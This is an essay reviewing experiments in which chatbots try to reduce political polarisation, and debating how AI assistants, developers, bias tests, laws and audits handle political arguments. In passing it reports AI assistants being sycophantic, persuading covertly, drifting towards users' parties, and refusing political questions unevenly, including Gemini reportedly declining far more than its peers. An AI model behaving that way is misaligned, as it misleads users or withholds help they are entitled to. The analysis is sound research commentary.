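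The persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the control chatbot did. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58 in the persuasive chatbot group and did not change in the control group. Most people gave the same answer before and after, so a minority must have moved much further than the average. The effect was still detectable a month later, in a survey that Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

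Hostility towards political opponents did not clearly fall among people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot. They said they understood their opponents better, but they felt no warmer towards them and were no more likely to think their opponents shared their moral values.

Walter's second experiment, on whether to reduce immigration, compared the AI with two alternatives. One group talked with a person from the other side, who could earn $1 by moving them towards the middle. Another group read a list of ten arguments, five for each side, which the AI and the human persuaders also had. On average, all three groups moved slightly closer to the midpoint, though the change in the group with human persuaders could be due to chance. The groups did not clearly differ from each other.

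We would expect this if AI persuades mainly by supplying information. The typical AI conversation included five arguments, more than the three in a typical human conversation but fewer than someone could read in the list. However, this experiment had no control group, and people at either end of a scale can only move towards the middle, so some of the apparent moderation may be random changes in people's answers.

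Participants also decided how much of a dollar to give to someone from the other side, and every group gave 20 to 25 cents on average. Because there was no control group, this shows only that the AI was no better than a list of arguments at making people generous to opponents. The human persuaders became slightly more moderate, but they felt a little colder towards the other side and said they understood it less.

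### Is the middle an improvement?

An earlier version of Walter's paper calls the midpoint a debatable target. It defends this choice by arguing that people tend to favour the status quo, and that "keep the current level of support" would have been the most common answer if the study had not excluded people who chose it. It contrasts this case with conspiracy theories, where the evidence clearly favours one side.

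Using "the current level" as the midpoint is a problem because that level changes. If Congress doubled aid to Ukraine, someone who still wanted the old amount would no longer be at the midpoint, and the chatbot would try to persuade them to accept the increase.

A halfway position can also be much harder to defend than one of the extremes. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification, while most men could vote at 21. This was between giving women no vote and the same vote as men, but its supporters had to explain why a woman of 29 was less fit to vote than a man of 21. A chatbot that persuaded campaigners for equal votes that this law was fair would have reduced issue polarisation by moving them away from the better-supported position.

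Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reducing polarisation is not a reasonable goal when one side's views are racist, sexist or otherwise opposed to a democratic constitution. They instead tested their chatbots on issues such as the budget deficit and energy policy.

Walter's main argument for depolarisation is that polarisation makes compromise difficult. That is a good reason to want people to accept compromises, but a weaker reason to move their opinions to the midpoint, because people can accept a compromise while still believing a different policy would be better.

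### Asking people for their own reasons

A chatbot can ask questions instead of arguing for a position. *Beyond argumentation* (Enríquez, 2025) reports two experiments with 5,000 participants on "Socratic dialogue", in which an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their own view. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), the AI introduced no outside information.

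The first experiment was about gun rules for people with mental illness. Participants with extreme positions moderated them more after Socratic dialogue than after writing a paragraph alone or getting an AI's help with their emotions or grammar. The conversations were probably short, since a registered plan that matches these experiments, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley and colleagues, 2025), gives an expected length of about two minutes. The plan specifies a slider from −5 to +5 for measuring people's positions.

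The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared Socratic dialogue with just one alternative, help with grammar. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and made more donations across party lines. The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had agreed most at the start. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their views, easily influenced by political leaders or seldom in contact with the other party. A month later, only part of the effects remained, and there was little sign that people had become more moderate on other issues.

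It is surprising that people became more moderate by giving arguments for their own side, because students in Brauer and colleagues' discussion groups became more extreme the more often they spoke. The difference may be that a questioner makes people explain how a policy would work. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Philip Fernbach and others in which explaining a policy's effects step by step made people less extreme by showing them how little they understood. Listing reasons did not have this effect.

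An analysis of the Socratic conversations found that people considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not get better. This is consistent with the idea that opinions depend on which arguments come to mind, because someone can know a good argument against their position but rarely think of it.

Questions from an AI may also improve later conversations between people. Li and colleagues put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss a policy. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with an AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those of groups who had watched an unrelated video, and 0.27 higher than those of groups who had answered similar questions alone in writing. The people who had talked with the AI also reported more empathy for those who disagreed.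 However, the same AI model asked the questions and scored the discussions. The researchers checked a sample of its scores by hand.

### Debating with an AI

In classroom debates, students who argue against their own opinion tend to become less polarised. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, expected the same with an AI. They had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, over issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some defended their own view against the AI, while others argued against their own view and the AI defended it. Another 58 people wrote an essay for or against their own view.

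Defending one's own view reduced issue polarisation by 0.20 standard deviations more than playing devil's advocate did, and hostility by 0.21 more, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The arguments people read can explain the effect on opinions. Those who defended their own view read an AI's case against it, while the devil's advocates read a fluent defence of what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates also failed to argue their assigned side, which would have weakened any effect of the exercise. But changes of opinion could account for only about 15% of the difference in hostility. The rest may have arisen because people found that a reasonable case could be made for the other side.

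The evidence that the AI itself reduced hostility is weak. Among people who defended their own view, hostility fell by 0.33 standard deviations more with the AI than with the essay, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all the conditions, the AI had no clear advantage over the essay. Among the two-thirds of participants who returned two weeks later, hostility had rebounded, but the second session was about a different issue, so they may still have felt warmer towards opponents on the first one.

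### An opponent who agrees

Hearing the other side's arguments is not the only thing that might reduce hostility. Kim and colleagues' chatbot sometimes claimed to support the other party while agreeing with the participant about an issue the participant had chosen. This table compares three versions of the chatbot with one that posed as an ally who agreed:

| The chatbot posed as | Affective polarisation (points out of 100) | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Willingness to have similar conversations (five-point scale) |
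|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| An ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| An opponent who disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

None of the three clearly changed participants' own positions. The effect of an opponent who disagreed also disappeared when the researchers counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

Kim and colleagues think the other two versions worked because they broke the expected link between party and opinion. People who talked to an opponent who agreed with them thought the two parties were almost ten points closer on the issue than people who talked to an agreeing ally did. But the study had no neutral conversation for comparison, so talking to such an ally could have caused some of the difference by making people more partisan.

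A month later, only one effect remained. People who had met a disagreeing ally still thought members of their own party were further from them on the issue.

### Why opinions and hostility change separately

Hruschka and Appel varied the tone of an AI's arguments in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. A GPT-4o-mini chatbot argued against each person's most extreme opinion. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's views and asked questions about them. A control group chatted about firefighters.

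Both versions made opinions less extreme by about the same amount, 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt one and 0.27 for the one that listened. But only the one that listened reduced hostility. On a feeling thermometer, its participants ended up 0.23 standard deviations warmer towards people who disagreed with them than the control group did, and 0.55 warmer than those who had talked to the blunt one. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have moderated people's opinions while making them like their opponents less. The researchers measured these effects only straight after the conversation. In the first experiment, the differences in opinion between the groups could have been due to chance, but the effect was clear when they combined the two experiments.

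| Conversation | Opinions | Hostility | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's chatbot, on Ukraine | 0.39 points closer to the midpoint | No clear change | Effect on opinions still present after a month |
| Socratic dialogue | Extreme positions became more moderate | More donations across party lines | Mixed after a month |
| Defending one's own view, compared with an essay | Moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side | Possibly lower | Hostility rebounded within two weeks |
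| Opponent who agreed | No clear change | 5.3 points lower | Gone after a month |
| Blunt counterarguments | Less extreme | Possibly higher | Not measured |
| Counterarguments with listening | Less extreme | Lower | Not measured |

Argyle and colleagues similarly found that an AI's arguments moved people closer to their opponents' views on immigration and school teaching, but had weaker and less consistent effects on how much they respected those opponents.

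This makes sense if opinions and hostility depend on different beliefs. Leila could accept Marcus's argument that free school lunches cost too much and still think he does not care about poor children. If she then learned that he volunteers at a food bank, she might like him more without changing her mind about the lunches. The account on which opinions follow arguments therefore mainly explains issue polarisation. To explain affective polarisation, we also need to know what people believe about their opponents and how they expect their opponents to treat them.

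Some of those beliefs are wrong, and information can correct them. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) found that Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican mildly favoured it. The researchers had Democrats spend ten minutes asking an AI that posed as a typical Republican about environmental policy. Afterwards, these Democrats rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with an AI. The AI made Republicans seem less environmentally minded than they are, but its portrayal was still closer to the truth than most Democrats' guesses.

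The cats-and-dogs chatbot was about as friendly as the Republican one in this experiment, so friendliness alone does not explain the result. In a later experiment, warmth was 10 points higher than in the control group right after a five-minute conversation, but only 1 point higher a week later, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

### Would people choose these conversations?

Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much people wanted to avoid such conversations by having 608 partisans repeatedly choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with a supporter of the other party and spending some time thinking about their own death. On average, the participants found the idea of the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was an AI.

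Talking to an AI opponent may make people more willing to talk to a real one. After five minutes with an AI opponent, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent rather than spend three minutes thinking about death, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

People also tend to prefer chatbots that take their side. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the ally who agreed with them, and Walter's participants enjoyed and trusted the persuasive chatbot less than the one that validated their opinions. An AI can reduce this problem by listening. People who talked to Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot were much more willing to talk to it again than those who talked to the blunt chatbot, and somewhat more willing to talk to a person who disagreed with them.

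The researchers paid people to take part in these experiments. If few people had such conversations by choice, overall polarisation would hardly change. People would probably also need to repeat the conversations, since most of the effects on hostility faded within weeks. None of these experiments tested whether regular conversations would produce a lasting change.

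## How should an AI assistant present political arguments?

Few people seek out a chatbot that tries to reduce polarisation, but many ask an ordinary assistant about politics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics. An assistant has to leave most arguments out of a short answer, and its choice of which to include can change what people think.

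An AI assistant should weight arguments by the evidence on questions of fact and give each side's strongest case on questions of values. It is hard to check whether an assistant does this, because an answer can be accurate, polite and evenly divided between the sides and still leave out the most important argument.

### Four ways to answer the same voter

Suppose Nora is voting in a referendum on free school lunches. She asks an assistant whether the lunches reduce the dropout rate, which is a question of fact, and whether taxpayers should feed children whose parents can afford lunch, which is mainly a question of values. Suppose also that there are ten equally good studies of the dropout rate, and eight found that the lunches reduce it.

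| Policy | Answer on the dropout rate | Answer on feeding richer children |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | None | None |
| List both sides equally | Two studies that found a fall and two that did not | Two arguments for and two against |
| Weight by evidence | Mostly the eight studies, with a short account of the other two | Evidence on cost and stigma, but no way to weigh fairness against them |
| State the best-supported view | "Probably yes", with reasons | "Yes" or "no", with reasons |

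**Declining** to present political arguments prevents the assistant from slanting them. CSIS suggests a limited version, in which assistants avoid contested subjects such as candidates' positions but still give voters practical facts, such as where to vote and who is on the ballot.

But Nora still has to vote, and she may have no better source. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because it favours the status quo. Assistants may also decline unevenly. Timoneda describes a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

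**Listing both sides equally** gives the company less discretion, and anyone can check whether the two lists are the same length. It suits Nora's second question, which facts alone can't settle. It creates false balance on her first question, because she sees two studies on each side and concludes that researchers are evenly split when the real ratio is eight to two. Equal lists can also be unfair on questions of values if the assistant picks one side's best arguments and the other side's worst.

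**Weighting by evidence** avoids false balance. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. These two standards can conflict, because a popular belief may have little evidence behind it. On questions of values, evidence can only establish a policy's consequences, so the weight given to each view must otherwise depend on how widely it is accepted. In 1850, this approach would have given little space to the case for women's votes. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which its models should plainly call wrong. But abolitionists were once a small minority, and people reached agreement about slavery only after a long argument.

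**Stating the best-supported view** is the most useful policy for someone who wants an answer. It is also more open than conveying that view through a selection of arguments, because Nora can see the verdict and challenge it. The main objection is that it gives one company a great deal of power. Suppose ten million voters ask the assistant about the referendum and its verdict changes one vote in a hundred. That would shift 100,000 votes to the same side. Thousands of human advisers might change as many votes, but they would disagree with one another, so many of the changes would cancel out.

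This objection is weaker for well-established facts, where independent advisers should mostly agree anyway. On questions of values, it is a good reason for an assistant to withhold its verdict unless asked.

Many political questions combine facts and values, so an assistant should usually separate them. It could tell Nora that the lunches probably reduce the dropout rate, and then give the best case for and against paying for richer children's lunches. The company still has discretion, since someone has to decide which facts are relevant and which questions the evidence has settled. Accurate answers may also look biased. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on how AI models discuss politics, cites research in which training models to be more truthful gave them a left-leaning slant.

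### What makes influence legitimate?

Any of these policies can change Nora's mind, which isn't necessarily bad. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) point out that someone who changes their view after learning the details of a complex policy may have benefited. They also describe common worries that AI influence may favour one political side, lead people away from the truth, or bypass their own judgement.

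Each worry suggests a standard, but none of these standards is enough alone. An assistant could treat both parties equally by misleading both. It could make only true claims and still mislead people by leaving out other true ones. Respect for people's judgement is a good aim but hard to measure from the text of a conversation.

Researchers could instead ask users whether an answer seems fair. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. This shows how to make answers seem fairer, which matters if people are to use them. But an answer can seem fair without being fair, just as an argument's perceived strength can differ from its soundness. For example, Nora can't object when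 an answer omits an argument she has never heard.

### Comparing AI with public deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues propose a standard that does not require anyone to agree on the right opinion. They ask whether an AI moves people in the same direction as informed discussion with other citizens does. Their test has five steps:

1. **Start with deliberative polls.** In these polls, a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then give their opinions again. The researchers took the results for 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023.
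2. **Recruit new participants.** They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on proposals from one of 12 topics, such as tax reform, voting rules and how chatbots should behave.
3. **Assign conversations at random.** About three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six AI models, which had no instructions to persuade them. The others chatted with a model about travel.
4. **Measure opinions again.** The researchers calculated the average change on each proposal.
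5. **Compare the two sets of changes.** If the AI has a similar influence to deliberation, proposals that gained support in the polls should also gain support after the AI conversations.

The changes tended to match, both on the general political proposals and on those about chatbots, and the match was unlikely to be due to chance. People who chatted about travel showed no such match. About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. The six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had similar effects.

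But unlike deliberation, the AI conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. On the general political questions, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points in the polls and rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations, though the rise was not clearly larger than in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not detectably change after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this.

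This is good evidence that ordinary discussion with these models was not pushing Americans in some wholly different direction from deliberation. It is weaker evidence that the influence was legitimate, for several reasons:

- **A match can hide a steady slant.** Suppose deliberation changes support for three left-wing proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and an AI changes it by +1, +2 and +3. The correlation is perfect, but the AI has moved people two points further left on every proposal.
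- **The same result can come from a different process.** Hewitt and colleagues call their standard procedural, but they compare how far opinions moved. An AI could produce the same changes with invented facts.
- **Deliberation may be biased or out of date.** Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. The researchers also left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.
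- **The AI may be right when the citizens were wrong.** It might know something important that the briefing materials omitted, and the test would count the resulting difference against it.

Hewitt and colleagues accept most of these limits and advise against training models to match the polls. That training could produce an assistant that steers people to the citizens' conclusions without giving them the citizens' reasons. The test is more useful as a warning. For example, if a model and deliberation moved people's views in opposite directions on a tax that the model's developer would have to pay, someone should find out why.

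### What developers promise

OpenAI's policy combines several approaches. On factual questions, its models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On most moral questions, they should give context and the best arguments for each position without taking a side. If a user asks for a one-sided argument, the models should generally write it.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that only an explicit instruction should override this objectivity, which should not "quietly drift". The Algorithms+Elections Project found a small shift towards users' own parties when ChatGPT's memory was on, which looks like this sort of drift. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also promises never to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through hidden instructions. That promise would rule out the covert persuasion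 in the basic income experiment, but training can also introduce a slant unintentionally.

The promise covers OpenAI's own products. Another company that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model can instruct it to oppose affirmative action, for example, and OpenAI accepts that users may not know about the instruction. Anthropic likewise lets businesses that build on Claude set their own political perspective, within its usage rules.

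In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral language and represent several perspectives on questions without a factual or moral consensus. Claude should also be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Anthropic puts these aims into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and rewards similar behaviour in training.

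xAI has published Grok's system prompt, but its owner's aims may differ from neutrality. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that Elon Musk wants Grok to be closer to his own outlook. Google seems to have relied more on declining. According to *LLM Civic Discourse*, press reports suggest that Gemini has been far more reluctant than other models to answer questions about politicians and elections.

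### What their tests would miss

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. An AI grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

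Of the older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were least objective when answering charged liberal questions. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of all responses were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses.

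Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of opposite requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending the Republican policy. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic later reported a 99% even-handedness score for its Claude 5.5 models. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, notes that the site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score. In the site's own small test, an outside AI judge rated two of these models even-handed on at least 34 of 36 pairs of mirror prompts.

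A model can score well on paired requests even if its individual answers are one-sided. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers, so most people who made just one of the two requests would have read only one side. That is reasonable when someone asks for a persuasive essay, but it makes the test weak evidence of what Nora would learn from an open question. The test could also reward false balance, since a model that honestly offers weaker evidence for a weaker claim may look less even-handed.

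OpenAI's test is better at catching answers that select true but one-sided points, because uneven coverage is one of the five faults it checks for. But the grader has to detect what is missing, and if the grader and the model were trained on similar text, both may miss the same argument. Anthropic found that its grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with one another on only 85%. This shows that AI graders are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

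Both tests grade a single reply to a single message and, as Timoneda points out, vary the wording of the question rather than the user. They would therefore miss tailoring that develops over a conversation or depends on an assistant's memory. Both also focus on American politics, and OpenAI leaves out answers that rely on web search, though many voters probably see such answers when they ask about a current election.

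### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It would clearly cover an assistant that invented evidence to trick people out of their savings. It would be much harder to enforce against one that gave Nora five accurate arguments for free lunches and none against, because a regulator would have to show both manipulation and significant harm.

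The Act also treats systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. A general assistant would probably fall outside this category if its developer intended it for other purposes, even if it influenced many votes. Other European laws may apply more broadly. *LLM Civic Discourse* reports that media companies and campaign groups have complained that Google's AI answers break the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

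US President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

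The order does not regulate what ChatGPT tells the public, but *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* argues that the order's effects will probably spread to public models, because training a separate version for the government is expensive. This gives the government indirect influence over what counts as neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological "dogma". People who think companies have too much power over political arguments have little reason to prefer that a president have that power.

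American state laws do little to regulate the political content of AI systems. According to *LLM Civic Discourse*, the main laws on advanced AI in California and New York deal mostly with security risks. Timoneda concludes that developers can change the political content of their systems without notice or any outside check.

### The case for outside audits

Independent audits could provide that check without giving a government the power to decide which answers are fair. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites long-term monitoring by outsiders that detected unannounced changes in how companies moderate politically sensitive topics.

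The results of an audit depend heavily on its design, as three tests from autumn 2026 show. In one, described in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), the design studio Convovo asked two models to name a single candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers used its developer interface and that this does not show what people see in ChatGPT.

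Researchers led by Chalmers instead had six models do 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues, which produced about 148,000 texts. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed sharply from the other models' on migration, crime and gender. When the Algorithms+Elections Project used real accounts to ask ChatGPT for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate.

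These findings are compatible, because a model can have a strong leaning that appears when it is forced to choose and still give mostly neutral answers otherwise. Forced-choice tests show how the model might answer if the company relaxed its policy or a user pressed hard enough. Tests with ordinary requests are a better guide to what most people read now.

A good audit would therefore use real accounts, open questions and conversations of several turns, and auditors would repeat it whenever a company changed its model. To detect omissions, they could ask supporters and opponents of a policy to list their own best arguments, then count how often the assistant mentions each one. If an assistant regularly gave Nora six of the supporters' ten arguments and two of the opponents' ten, the slant would be visible even if every sentence were true. The auditors would still have to judge whether better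 evidence for the supporters' arguments justified the difference.

Such audits are expensive, and auditors can be biased too, so it would help if several groups with different politics ran them. The auditors would also need to know what people really ask. Companies have this information, but users have good reason not to want strangers reading their conversations.

### Several voices instead of one

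Assistants could also stop giving political answers in a single authoritative voice. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, propose assistants that show several characters side by side, each with its own perspective. Nora might read replies from a parent who values equal treatment, a taxpayer who wants to limit spending and a researcher who describes the ten studies. She would have to compare their reasons instead of accepting a finished answer.

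Carro and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this, since a debate improved people's answers and a single advocate did not. But that debate had one right answer and one wrong one. A panel of characters might recreate false balance by giving a well-supported claim and a baseless one equal space, and people might read only the character they agree with. Ghosh and colleagues base their proposal on a review of earlier research and call for studies of how people use such designs.

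The characters would also usually come from the same model, so they could all omit the same argument. Using models from different companies might help, but the six models in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment moved people's opinions in much the same way. Real variety may require arguments that people on each side have written or chosen.
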